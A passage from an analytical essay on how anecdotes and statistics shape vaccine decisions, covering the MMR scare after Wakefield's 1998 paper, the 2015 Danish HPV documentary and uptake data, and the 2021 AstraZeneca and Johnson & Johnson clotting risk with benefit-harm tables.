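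Most of those viewers had presumably heard about MMR for years, so one more story added little, whereas someone who reads 20 posts about dysomeria knows nothing else about it. People also tend to know little about a new vaccine, so stories may do the most damage in the months after its introduction, when reliable statistics on rare harms are scarcest.

Research outside vaccination suggests that the subject matter also favours stories. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 61 papers comparing the persuasive power of anecdotes and statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected them directly, and statistics were more persuasive otherwise. A parent's decision about a vaccine meets all three conditions. The ease with which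 memorable cases come to mind may explain less of this effect than psychologists once assumed. In an experiment in *Facts Tell, Stories Sell*, an anti-vaccine message written as a story had no more effect on the availability heuristic than one written as plain exposition, though there were signs that people resisted the two to different degrees. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which stories met less resistance than other messages, which would help to explain how a story can influence people who do not fully believe it.

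## MMR after 1998 and HPV in Denmark: vivid stories in the news

In the message-board experiments, stories of harm made an invented vaccine seem riskier even to people who had just read the official rate. Parents hear such stories from newspapers, television and friends, along with advice from doctors and politicians, before deciding about their own child. Two vaccine scares give some idea of how they respond. One followed a 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine. The other concerned the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, and peaked in Denmark in 2015. Neither was an experiment, so it is hard to separate the effect of the stories from other influences.

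### Wakefield's paper and American injury reports

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The paper covered 12 children and had no comparison group, so it could not have established a link. A later investigation found that the data did not support the claim and found credible evidence of misconduct. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

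Hardly any American surveys had asked about MMR safety before 1998, so Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*, instead measured public worry using the 74,850 MMR reports that the American reporting system VAERS received from 1990 to 2019.

Their method, regression discontinuity, tests for a break in a trend at a known date. The researcher fits one line to the monthly counts before the date and another to the counts after it, then measures the gap between the lines at that date. If the first line had reached 150 reports a month by the end of February 1998 and the second started at 220, the estimated effect would be 70 reports a month. Slow changes such as population growth affect the slopes of the lines but should not create a gap. The estimate relies on the assumption that nothing else affecting reports changed at the same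 time.

The gap averaged 70 reports a month across six versions of the analysis, with a margin of error from 52 to 89. There were fewer than 2,000 MMR reports a year before the 1998 paper, so this was a rise of at least 40%. One sentence in the study gives the 70 as a weekly figure, but that would mean about 3,700 extra reports a year, which is too many because annual totals didn't pass 4,000 until 2004.

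Motta and Stecula repeated the test with the Hib vaccine, which young children also receive and which Wakefield had not criticised, and found no significant jump. However, their Hib model allowed the earlier trend to curve, whereas their MMR analysis used straight lines, so the two tests are not quite alike. American states were also gradually extending the requirement for a second MMR dose to more schoolchildren in the late 1990s, which would produce more MMR reports but not more Hib reports. Fitting straight lines to several years of data can make a gradual rise look like a sudden jump, so some of the 70 extra reports may have come from extra doses.

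American children were getting the same vaccine in March 1998 as in January, so the extra reports are evidence of concern. A paper published in London could change what parents and doctors noticed and thought worth reporting, but not how dangerous the vaccine was. Jamieson, Jamieson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination*, point out that the CDC encourages people to report a problem even when they are unsure of the cause. By March 2023, VAERS held 19,476 reports of deaths after Covid-19 vaccination, and the CDC had attributed nine deaths to a vaccine. The reports are still useful as a warning. In the late 1990s, reports of bowel obstruction in 15 infants led to the withdrawal of a rotavirus vaccine.

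Motta and Stecula also examined how the paper might have reached the public. They collected 674 stories on measles or MMR from major American newspapers and broadcasters between 1996 and 2000, and used software to score each by its balance of positive and negative words. Coverage became about 10% more negative after the paper, although this result only approached statistical significance in three of the four versions of the analysis. Word counts are also a crude measure, since an article that debunks a link with autism may contain as many negative words as one that promotes it. Even if the news became more alarming, it may have had its effect through doctors, who might have started to look for symptoms they had previously ignored.

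Although reports increased, Motta and Stecula cite earlier research that found the scare had only a small and brief effect on MMR refusal in the United States. They reasonably consider refusal too blunt a measure to detect a change in opinion, but this means their study found worry rather than a change in who was vaccinated.

### MMR coverage in Britain

As parents worried about MMR, the share of two-year-olds in England who had received a dose fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and it did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Uptake was lowest about six years after Wakefield's paper. If the paper alone had frightened parents, uptake should have fallen most sharply in 1998, so years of repeated coverage seem a better explanation. *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark* (Suppli, Hansen and colleagues, 2018) cites a British study that linked a local newspaper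 campaign to lower MMR uptake.

The recovery did not last. Childhood vaccination rates in England have declined since 2013–14, according to the BMJ Group's *UK childhood vaccination rates fall in babies but stabilise at age 5*, and in 2025–26 only 84.4% of British five-year-olds had received both MMR doses. In January 2026 the World Health Organization announced that the UK had lost its measles elimination status. The UK Parliament's *No time to lose to reverse the decline in childhood vaccination rates* (2026) reports that MMR rates have fallen more than 30 times faster in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived. Poor access to clinics could produce that pattern without any change in how parents judge risk, so Wakefield may not be to blame for this decline.

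### The Danish documentary and uptake by birth year

Denmark began offering the HPV vaccine to 12-year-old girls in 2009, free of charge and through family doctors. In February 2013 newspapers began publishing critical articles about side effects and doctors' conflicts of interest. On 26 March 2015, TV2 broadcast *The Vaccinated Girls – Sick and Abandoned*, in which young women described illnesses they believed the vaccine had caused. The programme also suggested that the health authorities had not been open about serious side effects. *Resilience of HPV vaccine uptake in Denmark* (Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer, 2020) reports that Danish media referred to the programme 170 times by the end of April. The number of negative articles rose from 140 in 2014 to 1,329 in 2015.

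Denmark records every vaccination, so Hansen and colleagues could follow all 328,779 girls born from 1997 to 2006. The table shows how many received a first dose.

| Birth year | Year the girls turned 12 | First dose in that year | First dose by the year they turned 16, or by February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2011 | 75% | 95% |
| 2000 | 2012 | 75% | 95% |
| 2001 | 2013 | 68% | 89% |
| 2002 | 2014 | 60% | 84% |
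| 2003 | 2015 | 30% | 80% |
| 2004 | 2016 | 25% | 79% |
| 2005 | 2017 | 37% | 73% |
| 2006 | 2018 | 46% | 55% |

The decline began two years before the documentary. After adjusting for season and age, Hansen and colleagues found that uptake fell to 84% of its earlier level in the period of critical newspaper articles and to 50% in the two years after the broadcast. The documentary therefore probably made an existing decline much worse. Suppli and colleagues compared monthly vaccinations with 8,524 news items and found no significant relationship before July 2013. From then on, more coverage was associated with fewer vaccinations, with a moderate correlation of −0.52. Some of the influence ran the other way, since newspapers also reported the fall in vaccination.

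Many parents postponed the HPV vaccine instead of refusing it. According to Suppli and colleagues, only 54% of girls born in 2003 had received a first dose by June 2017, but 80% had by February 2019. Delay is much easier to defend than refusal because the vaccine works best before a girl becomes sexually active and the cancer usually takes decades to develop, so a parent of a 12-year-old could wait a year for better evidence with little added risk. But some girls never caught up. Hansen and colleagues estimate that about 26,000 fewer girls had started the vaccine by early 2019 than if uptake had held steady. They expect this to lead to more than 180 cervical cancers and 45 deaths, although their stated assumptions give about 164 and 41.

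### Reported side effects and the European review

Reports of suspected side effects from the HPV vaccine in Denmark rose from 95 in 2012 to 821 in 2015, according to Suppli and colleagues, while the number of girls starting the vaccine halved. More vaccination cannot explain the rise, which resembles the pattern in American MMR reports after 1998. Hansen and colleagues suggest that news coverage led people to blame the vaccine for unexplained symptoms they already had. They cite research from New Zealand in which reports about the HPV vaccine followed the volume of news articles.

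In July 2015 Denmark asked for a European review of two conditions: complex regional pain syndrome (CRPS), lasting pain in a limb, and postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races on standing and the patient may feel dizzy, faint and exhausted. The European Medicines Agency's *Review concludes evidence does not support that HPV vaccines cause CRPS* (2015) estimates that each condition affects about 150 in every million girls aged 10 to 19 each year, with or without the vaccine. The reviewers found no evidence that rates among vaccinated girls differed. The agency's *HPV vaccines* (2015), which confirmed the finding two weeks later, explains that the review also considered several scenarios for under-reporting and cases that did not fully meet the diagnostic criteria.

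These base rates show how a documentary can find real patients even if the vaccine harms nobody. About 33,000 Danish girls are born each year, so about 230,000 are aged 12 to 18. Some 35 of them would develop CRPS in a typical year, and at least as many would develop POTS. When nearly nine in ten have had the vaccine, around 60 vaccinated girls a year would fall ill by coincidence. Their suffering is real and did follow vaccination, but it is a mistake to infer from this that the vaccine caused it. No individual girl's story could reveal the mistake, because that requires a comparison with unvaccinated girls.

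Under the break-even formula, the official figures were far from justifying refusal. Hansen and colleagues put a Danish woman's lifetime chance of cervical cancer at 0.9% and assume that the vaccine prevents 70% of cases, so it would spare about 6,300 women in every million. Even if the vaccine caused every case of both syndromes that occurs in a year, about 300 per million girls, the cancers prevented would outnumber the illnesses 21 to 1. A parent could reasonably consider a disabling illness at 13 worse than a cancer at 45, but it would have to be more than 21 times as bad to justify refusal.

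### Availability and the missing stories of disease

The usual explanation for scares like these is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A parent who has watched the documentary can immediately picture a sick girl, but nobody can point out a woman whom the vaccine saved from cancer, because she is healthy. Parents also do not see cervical cancer among their 12-year-old's classmates. Measles was similarly hard to picture by 1998, because vaccination had made it so rare that few young parents had seen a case.

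Stories about disease seem to help vaccination. Suppli and colleagues cite American research in which flu vaccination of young children increased after heavy news coverage of a severe flu season. In Denmark, a young actor died of cervical cancer in December 2012, and news coverage and Google searches about the HPV vaccine then rose steeply. Of 20 articles that Suppli and colleagues sampled from 2012, 19 focused on the vaccine's benefits. In 2015, only six of 20 did, and 11 focused on a possible link with side effects.

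These studies provide little evidence for the mechanism itself, because they did not ask parents how common they thought the side effects were. Danish searches for "HPV side effects" rose sharply, which shows that the subject had caught people's attention, but a worried parent might search without believing that the harm is common, as in probability neglect. Pachur found that people judge the frequency of deaths mostly from deaths among people they know, which also counts against a strong effect of news. That finding may apply less here, because few parents know a girl with POTS, and television may be their only source of examples.

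The documentary also suggested that officials had withheld information. Parents who believed this had a reason to give less weight to the official rates and more to the sick girls' stories. The European review was a rough test of this. Worldwide news coverage of HPV vaccines peaked on the day the agency published its finding, according to *Application of real-time global media monitoring and ‘derived questions’ for enhancing communication*, and Denmark had more articles that autumn than any other European country. Yet only 25% of girls who turned 12 in 2016 had the vaccine that year, fewer than in 2015. Parents who had only been waiting for an authoritative answer should have come back. Those who stayed away may have found the girls' stories more persuasive than the statistics, or they may not have trusted the agency.

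### Politics, doctors and general distrust

Politicians added to the alarm. Suppli and colleagues report that the chair of the Danish parliament's health committee voiced great concern about the vaccine's safety. Hansen and colleagues call for research into the role of Denmark's early decision to compensate several people for harms they attributed to the vaccine. Parents could reasonably have taken either the chair's concern or the compensation as a sign that something was wrong.

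Doctors may also have mattered, since Danish girls get the vaccine from their family doctor. Suppli and colleagues cite studies showing that doctors consider the newest vaccines less important and often present the HPV vaccine as optional. But they do not show that Danish doctors became more doubtful about the vaccine after 2013, so the doctors' influence remains a plausible guess.

*Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a March 2013 newspaper story in Japan, about a girl who had difficulty walking and doing maths after vaccination, led to a wave of similar coverage. In June the Japanese government stopped actively recommending the vaccine, and uptake fell from at least 70% to below 1% within a year. Danish officials kept recommending the vaccine, and uptake there halved. The two countries differ in many other ways,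 but the comparison suggests that alarming stories do far more damage when the authorities appear to confirm them.

Ellingson and colleagues included only countries where a scare had disrupted vaccination. They left out Britain, where a girl died early in the HPV programme from causes unrelated to the vaccine and uptake held up. Their cases can show how a scare unfolds, but not how often frightening stories leave uptake unchanged. Even in Denmark, negative coverage of MMR at another time does not seem to have reduced uptake.

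If parents had lost trust in vaccines generally, uptake of other vaccines should have fallen too. Gørtz, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *The contagious nature of a vaccine scare*, tested this with records of 827,716 Danish children. Girls were due their second MMR dose at the same age as the HPV vaccine, and 91% of girls who got both vaccines got them in the same week. Before the HPV programme began, uptake of that MMR dose was already slightly higher among girls than boys, by 1.6 percentage points for children born in 1995. The gap grew to 4.3 points for those born in 1999 and disappeared when HPV uptake fell. Some parents who avoided the HPV vaccine evidently skipped or delayed the whole appointment.

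Bigaard and Franceschi (2020), in *Vaccination against HPV*, report that the HPV scare did not affect uptake of the vaccines given to young children, which is above 90%. This is evidence against a general collapse of trust in vaccines, since the parents of toddlers saw the same television coverage. Boys' coverage with the second MMR dose did fall, from 83% of those born in 1996–2000 to 79% of those born in 2001–2003, so the scare may have had a smaller effect on trust.

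Gørtz and colleagues also found that HPV uptake fell most among daughters of the most educated mothers and least among those of the least educated. Lübker and Lynge (2018) report in *Stronger responders* that girls in high-income municipalities were the first to get the vaccine and that the later decline was slightly steeper among them. The recent pattern in England is the opposite, with uptake falling most in poor areas. The Danish findings suggest that better-off families responded faster to both good and bad news, and make it unlikely that the scare mainly affected people who couldn't understand the figures.

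### The 2017 campaign

Danish health professionals at first responded with facts about safety, without success. Bigaard and Franceschi write that many citizens perceived these doctors and officials as arrogant. In May 2017 the Danish Health Authority, the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association launched a campaign that combined facts with personal stories from women who had had cervical cancer or its precursors, and from parents who had hesitated before vaccinating. Staff answered mothers' questions on Facebook, and students monitored the pages to keep false claims from taking over. The planners had estimated that 14% of people were unwilling to vaccinate their children and 34% were hesitant, and they aimed the campaign at the hesitant group.

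The number of girls receiving a first dose rose from 15,044 in 2016 to 31,000 in 2017, then to 37,124 in 2018 as older girls caught up. Bigaard and Franceschi report that the share of parents in doubt about the vaccine fell from 38% to 14%, and the share who rejected it from 16% to 5%. Half of those still in doubt worried about serious side effects. Ellingson and colleagues put coverage at 47% in 2016 and 89% in 2024.

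The campaign had no comparison group, so how much it contributed to the rise in vaccinations is uncertain. Negative coverage was fading, perhaps partly because of the campaign. A newer vaccine, which protects against nine types of the virus, also arrived in November 2017. Vaccinations dropped sharply in October and surged in November, as they would if parents had been waiting for it. Many girls had also missed their dose, so there were more left to vaccinate.

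It is also unclear whether the personal stories persuaded Danish mothers. Kuru and colleagues showed Americans edited news videos about MMR, including one about families whose children had caught measles or were in danger from it. That video changed people's views no more than one about aspirin, but an expert's account of the vaccine's safety did have an effect. However, the Americans saw only one short clip, while Danish mothers saw stories for months and could ask questions.

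### Accurate stories and posts on social media

The Danish girls described their symptoms accurately but were probably wrong about the cause. Other stories are right about both. The MMR vaccine can cause a rash, a fever and occasionally a seizure, and a journalist who interviews a parent whose child had one of these reactions may report it accurately. Kuru and colleagues argue that such a report can still mislead, because viewers may conclude that the reaction is more common or more serious than it is. Fact-checkers would find no error to correct. One true case also seems to refute a flat assurance that "the vaccine is safe", whereas a stated rate of reactions already allows for such cases.

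In their experiment, though, the only significant effect of the mother's story was to lower support for pro-vaccine policies by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The contrast with Denmark, where more than a thousand negative articles appeared in 2015, suggests that repetition and the newness of the vaccine both matter.

Posts on social media are another form of repeated exposure. In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) examined 26 million tweets from February to August 2021 that they could trace to American counties, of which 2.2 million opposed vaccination. They estimated each county's exposure from how often its users retweeted people in other counties and how many antivaccine tweets those counties produced. They fitted an epidemic model in which exposure makes people who were willing to be vaccinated unwilling.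 When they shuffled the exposure figures among counties, the relationship between antivaccine tweets and vaccine hesitancy disappeared, as it should if exposure mattered.

They estimate that the tweets led about 14,000 people to refuse vaccination, which caused at least 510 additional Covid-19 cases and 8 deaths. In their model, 27 million Americans became unwilling to be vaccinated over the same months, so the tweets account for about one in 2,000 of them. The real number of refusals caused by the tweets could be even lower, since the model assumes that unwilling people never change their minds, and many Danish parents did.

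The estimate amounts to about 1 American in 23,000, whereas the Danish scare left about 8% of girls in the ten birth years studied without a dose they would otherwise have had. Much of that gap may come from the methods. Bollenbacher and colleagues could detect an effect only where some counties saw more antivaccine tweets than others. Their model allowed for a nationwide drift in opinion, and that drift would have included the effect of a frightening story that reached the whole country at once, as the documentary did in Denmark.

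## Blood clots after Covid-19 vaccination in 2021: a rare harm that was real

In 2021 people became afraid of a harm that vaccines did cause, whereas the young women in the Danish documentary were probably wrong about what had made them ill. The Covid-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson occasionally caused thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), in which a patient has serious blood clots, often in the veins of the brain, along with a low count of platelets, which normally help blood to clot. Nearly one in five British patients with TTS died. At first nobody knew how common the syndrome was, and the official estimate kept rising while millions of people were deciding whether to be vaccinated.

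### Suspensions and age limits

On 25 February 2021 Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), mentioned to the government's vaccine advisers, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), that there might be a problem with low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Lim (2025), who chaired the committee's work on Covid-19, describes this and later meetings to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim*.

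Other European countries acted sooner. Several stopped using the vaccine in the second week of March, and the European Medicines Agency began investigating 15 cases of clots in deep veins and 22 cases of clots that had reached the lungs. According to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, a study of 28 European countries, 17 EU member states had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain. On 18 March the agency declared the vaccine safe to use.

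Clots in the legs and lungs are common, so some vaccinated people would have had them anyway, just as some vaccinated Danish girls would have developed POTS. MHRA's *UK regulator confirms that people should continue to receive the COVID-19 vaccine*, also from 18 March, reported no sign that such clots were more frequent after vaccination. But the regulator was still investigating five British patients, among 11 million people vaccinated, who had a clot in the brain's veins together with low platelets. In Germany the reported rate of this much rarer combination was already 4 per million doses. Most of the clots that caused the first alarm were coincidences, but the small group of cases with this combination was a real side effect.

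Britain kept giving the AstraZeneca vaccine to the people it had reached by then, mostly those who were over 50, had health conditions that put them at risk or worked in health and social care. The JCVI put off its final advice on healthy adults under 50, which in effect kept the vaccine from them. On 7 April the MHRA announced 79 clotting cases and 19 deaths, and JCVI (2021) advised that healthy people under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine. A month later it extended this advice to people under 40. Its reasons, set out in *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021), included low infection rates and a promising supply of other vaccines.

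On 13 April, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the United States. According to *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, the agencies had received six reports of clots in the brain's veins after about 6.8 million doses. The pause ended on 23 April.

### How the estimates grew

The table shows how the British estimate for AstraZeneca changed. The final row comes from the MHRA's *Coronavirus vaccine*. The other rows come from the regulator's announcements and three bulletins by the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS): *MHRA reports latest Yellow Card reporting data on blood clots*, *Coronavirus vaccine* and *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40*.

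| Date of the count | Cases reported | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2021 | 5 (brain clots only) | 0.5 |
| 24 March 2021 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 31 March 2021 | 79 | 3.9 |
| 14 April 2021 | 168 | 7.9 |
| 28 April 2021 | 242 | 10.5 |
| 23 November 2022 | 394 (first or unknown dose) | 15.9 |

The final rate is more than 30 times the first, but the first row counts only brain clots, while the others include clots in other major veins. The rate for brain clots alone still rose from 0.5 to at most 6.5 per million first doses. The estimate for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine grew less, from 0.9 per million doses (six cases in 6.8 million) to 3.8 per million. American officials reached the higher figure after they, too, had widened the definition to include clots outside the brain.

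June Raine, the MHRA's chief executive, said on 7 April that although reports had increased over the previous week, so had vaccinations. Between 24 and 31 March, doses rose by 12% and reports by 163%, so most of the new reports must have concerned people vaccinated by 24 March. After an expert meeting on 17 March, the MHRA had agreed to call for reports of suspected cases, and doctors who now knew what to look for could recognise the syndrome in patients they had already treated. The programme's gradual move to younger adults also pushed up the rate. The final rate after a first dose is 21.8 per million for people aged 18 to 49 and 11.3 per million for older people.

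In late March the true rate was several times the official one, though anyone who guessed so then would have sounded like a vaccine sceptic. Doctors initially miss cases of a newly recognised illness, which is a reason to allow a margin for error when a safety problem first emerges. It is a much weaker reason to distrust the figures for a vaccine that doctors have used for decades, such as MMR.

### Clots caused and intensive care avoided

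On 7 April 2021, the Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that specialises in explaining risk, helped the British public weigh the vaccine's harms against its benefits. Its *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) compared the number of clots the vaccine would cause with the number of Covid-19 patients it would keep out of intensive care.

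The centre chose intensive care for the comparison because it judged that needing intensive care for Covid-19 felt about as bad as having a clot that can kill or permanently disable. Alexandra Freeman, the centre's executive director, explains in The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) that a useful comparison pairs two events that feel about equally bad but differ in how likely they are. Telling people that a clot is as unlikely as a lottery win doesn't help them understand the risk, because a win feels nothing like a clot.

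The figures are per 100,000 people vaccinated. They cover 16 weeks of protection and assume that the vaccine prevents 80% of intensive-care admissions at every age.

| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low infection | Admissions prevented, medium infection | Admissions prevented, high infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
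| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |
| 70–79 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 26.7 | not given |

The low infection rate is two new infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the British rate in March 2021. The medium rate is six, as in February, and the high rate is 20, as at the peak of the second wave. At the low rate, about 2.2% of people would catch the virus over the 16 weeks. A column in UnHerd (2021) misread that rate as meaning that two people in 10,000 had the virus at any one time.

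For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 intensive-care admissions for every clot it caused at the low infection rate, and about 640 at the high rate. For people in their twenties, clots slightly outnumbered prevented admissions at the low rate, but the vaccine prevented two admissions per clot at the medium rate and six at the high rate. By the break-even calculation, a person in their sixties was safer with the vaccine if their chance of infection over the period was above about 1 in 3,000, and a person in their twenties only if it was above about 1 in 30.

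These are the April estimates, and the final clot rates were higher, at 2.2 per 100,000 people aged 18 to 49 and 1.1 per 100,000 people aged 50 and over. With the final rates, the vaccine still prevented about 13 admissions for every clot among people in their sixties at the low infection rate. Among people in their thirties, it prevented 2.7 admissions against about 2.2 clots, which is close to even. The April estimates had put that ratio above 3 to 1. The JCVI's move from an age limit of 30 to one of 40 therefore looks justified in hindsight.

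By the end of April the infection rate had dropped to about 0.6 per 10,000 a day, and the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) added a "very low exposure" version of the comparison. If we scale the April figures down to that rate, the vaccine prevents 0.8 admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties, 1.7 for those in their forties and 4.2 for those in their sixties. Compared with the final clot rates, these figures go against the vaccine for people in their forties but still favour it by almost 4 to 1 for people in their sixties.

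The calculation understates the vaccine's benefits in other ways. The Winton Centre stresses that for each intensive-care admission the vaccine prevents, it may spare many more people an ordinary hospital stay or long Covid, and that vaccinated people are also less likely to infect others. The European Medicines Agency's *Annex Vaxzevria Art53 visual risk contextualisation* also compared the clots with hospital admissions. Protection lasts longer than 16 weeks, while nearly all of the clot risk comes with the first dose. Infection rates rose again that summer, so the low rates that led some people to refuse the vaccine in May were soon out of date.

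### The same refusal at 25 and at 65

In a hypothetical case, two healthy people, aged 25 and 65, turned down the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 because they were afraid of clots. Neither could get a different vaccine soon.

On the figures above, going without the vaccine made the 25-year-old marginally safer from the most serious harms and the 65-year-old far less safe. To justify refusing by weighing the two harms, the 65-year-old would have to consider a clot about 70 times as bad as intensive care, or 13 times as bad on the final rates. The omission bias that Ritov and Baron measured is far too small for that, and probability weighting alone cannot reverse the choice. The 65-year-old more likely expected never to catch the virus, did not believe the figures or did not consider how likely the clots were.

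The 25-year-old may have reasoned no better. Someone who heard "blood clots" and refused without asking how common they were would have made the right choice by luck, and would probably have refused at 65 too. We can't tell from a single refusal whether the person handled the risk well. We would learn more from knowing whether they would have accepted the vaccine if they had been older or if infections had been rising.

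Age was also only a rough guide to an individual's risk. Lim quotes minutes from 1 April that list younger people who should still be offered the AstraZeneca vaccine. People under 40 with certain health conditions were on the list because their risk from Covid-19 was similar to a healthy 65-year-old's. Health and care workers were on it because they met more infected people and could infect patients.

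The committee treated a third group, people under 40 who lived with someone whose immune system was weak, as a harder case. These people would take a small risk almost entirely for another person's benefit, so members insisted that they needed a very clear account of the risks. Refusal was not an error about their own safety, so whether it was wrong depended on what they owed the person they lived with.

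### The effect of an alternative vaccine

The comparison so far is between AstraZeneca and no vaccine. Someone who could have the Pfizer vaccine on the same day would get the protection without the risk of TTS, so it made sense to prefer Pfizer at every age.

The Winton Centre notes that if the alternative would come later, people have to weigh the clot risk against the risk of catching the virus while they wait. By its figures, at the low infection rate, the vaccine prevented 0.8 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties over 16 weeks, or 0.05 a week. The clot risk was 1.1 per 100,000, or 22 times the weekly benefit, so waiting up to 22 weeks was safer than having AstraZeneca at once. The table repeats this calculation for other ages and infection rates, using the April estimates of the clot risk.

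| Age | Longest worthwhile wait, low infection | Medium infection | High infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 22 weeks | 8 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 30–39 | 5 weeks | 11 days | 4 days |
| 40–49 | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 60–69 | under 2 days | half a day | 4 hours |

With the final clot rates, the time worth waiting for another vaccine increases to about nine days for people in their sixties at the low infection rate. For a young adult in a country with a good supply of other vaccines, declining AstraZeneca made sense at almost any infection rate. In a country that would have no other vaccine for six months, the same person might have been better off accepting it.

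The alternatives also had harms. By November 2022 the MHRA had received about 10 reports of heart muscle inflammation per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. The rate was highest among people aged 18 to 29, though most patients recovered quickly. This reduces Pfizer's advantage for young adults but doesn't remove it, because 18% of patients with TTS died.

The clots were also no reason to refuse Pfizer or Moderna. People who turned down every Covid-19 vaccine because of the AstraZeneca news applied a finding about one product to others for which there was no comparable evidence. The British regulator received 33 reports of clots with low platelets after Pfizer, but it had not warned of a link, and the number of Pfizer doses was very large.

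### What the news did to confidence

Confidence in vaccination seems to have dipped and then mostly recovered. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* compared survey answers from the weeks around the European suspensions. Vaccine hesitancy was 4 percentage points higher in the week after the suspension than in the week before, with no sign that it had already been rising. The increase was largely confined to that week. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038), so its size is uncertain.

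The number of doses given is a better test of the pauses' effect than people's opinions. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the change in uptake in countries that had paused the vaccine with the change in countries that had not. It found no significant difference for first or second doses, whether counting all Covid-19 vaccines or AstraZeneca alone. AstraZeneca's share of doses was low and grew slowly, but the trend was similar in both groups.

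This result reflects the effect of an official pause much more than the effect of the clots themselves, because people in every country had heard about the clots. If a suspension in Germany also worried people in countries that carried on, the comparison would underestimate the damage. Vaccine was also scarce in spring 2021, so doses that worried people turned down could go to others. The move away from AstraZeneca may have been due more to age limits and government purchases than to public fear.

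*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large US internet surveys conducted around the Johnson & Johnson pause. Two-thirds of respondents knew about the pause, and 44% of those could name blood clots as the reason without prompting. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause, then levelled off. This rise need not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the most willing people were getting vaccinated in those weeks, leaving an unvaccinated group that was more hesitant on average.

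The surveys suggest that concern extended to other vaccines. Unvaccinated people who said the pause had made them less willing to be vaccinated were less inclined to have any Covid-19 vaccine, including those that had never been paused. *Stemming the tide of distrust* reports a similar pattern from a survey in which 23% of unvaccinated respondents had reacted strongly to the pause. These respondents were also much more doubtful that Covid-19 vaccines worked, even after the researchers allowed for other kinds of distrust. A rare clotting risk is not evidence about how well a vaccine prevents disease, so either the fear of clots grew into a general suspicion or, more plausibly, people who were already suspicious used the pause to justify their reluctance.

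### Politics and the judgement of risk

Political views also affected how people saw the pause. In *Political ideology shapes risk and benefit judgments of COVID-19 vaccines*, Rubaltelli, Dickert and colleagues (2023) asked people whether they supported the pause and why. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to oppose it, which the researchers attributed partly to liberals rating the vaccines' benefits as higher than the risks. Liberals also explained their opinions in more analytic language and had a more positive attitude to the vaccine.

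A person's risk of a clot depends on factors such as age and sex, and hardly at all on how they vote. If judgements of risk and benefit followed politics, people were probably using a general feeling about vaccines to judge one product. That fits the idea that a risk is a feeling and not a number, for which Freeman cites Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the paper. The order of causes is uncertain, however. The statistical method can show that ideology, ratings and opinions of the pause are related in the expected way, but people who disliked the pause for some other reason might have rated the vaccine more favourably as a result.

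Analytic language doesn't guarantee that the conclusion was right, either. Supporters of the pause had a good case. Americans could get Pfizer or Moderna instead, so stopping one vaccine for ten days did most of them little harm, and the clot rate turned out to be about four times the first estimate. Opponents could reasonably reply that the risk was tiny and that the announcement would frighten people away from vaccination altogether. Which position is right depends on how the public responds to a pause, which is a separate question from how dangerous the vaccine is.

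### Did pausing protect trust or damage it?

Lim defends Britain's decision to carry on. In mid-March hospital admission rates were highest among people over 40, many in their fifties had not yet had a first dose, and very few people had had a second. Stopping would have left them unprotected for longer. Lim also argues that a general suspension would have suggested that every vaccine was dangerous to everyone, causing an "unjustified loss in vaccine confidence". The committee had worried about this from early on. The minutes of its 25 March meeting record a warning that raising concerns too soon could damage the programme.

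The UnHerd columnist went further and called the suspensions "stupid and harmful". Although the calculation was close for people under 30, the columnist was certain that the suspensions had caused more deaths than they prevented.

The Winton Centre's figures give a rough estimate of the direct harm. Delaying the vaccine by a week for a million people in their sixties leads to about 9 extra intensive-care admissions at the low infection rate and about 80 at the high rate. For a million people in their twenties, it leads to less than one at the low rate. A suspension of a few days therefore did modest harm where infections were low and much more where they were high. If the same people then took the same vaccine, the suspension prevented no clots. The suspensions could have been as harmful as the columnist believed only if they had caused a large and lasting loss of confidence, and the studies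 of hesitancy and doses found no such loss.

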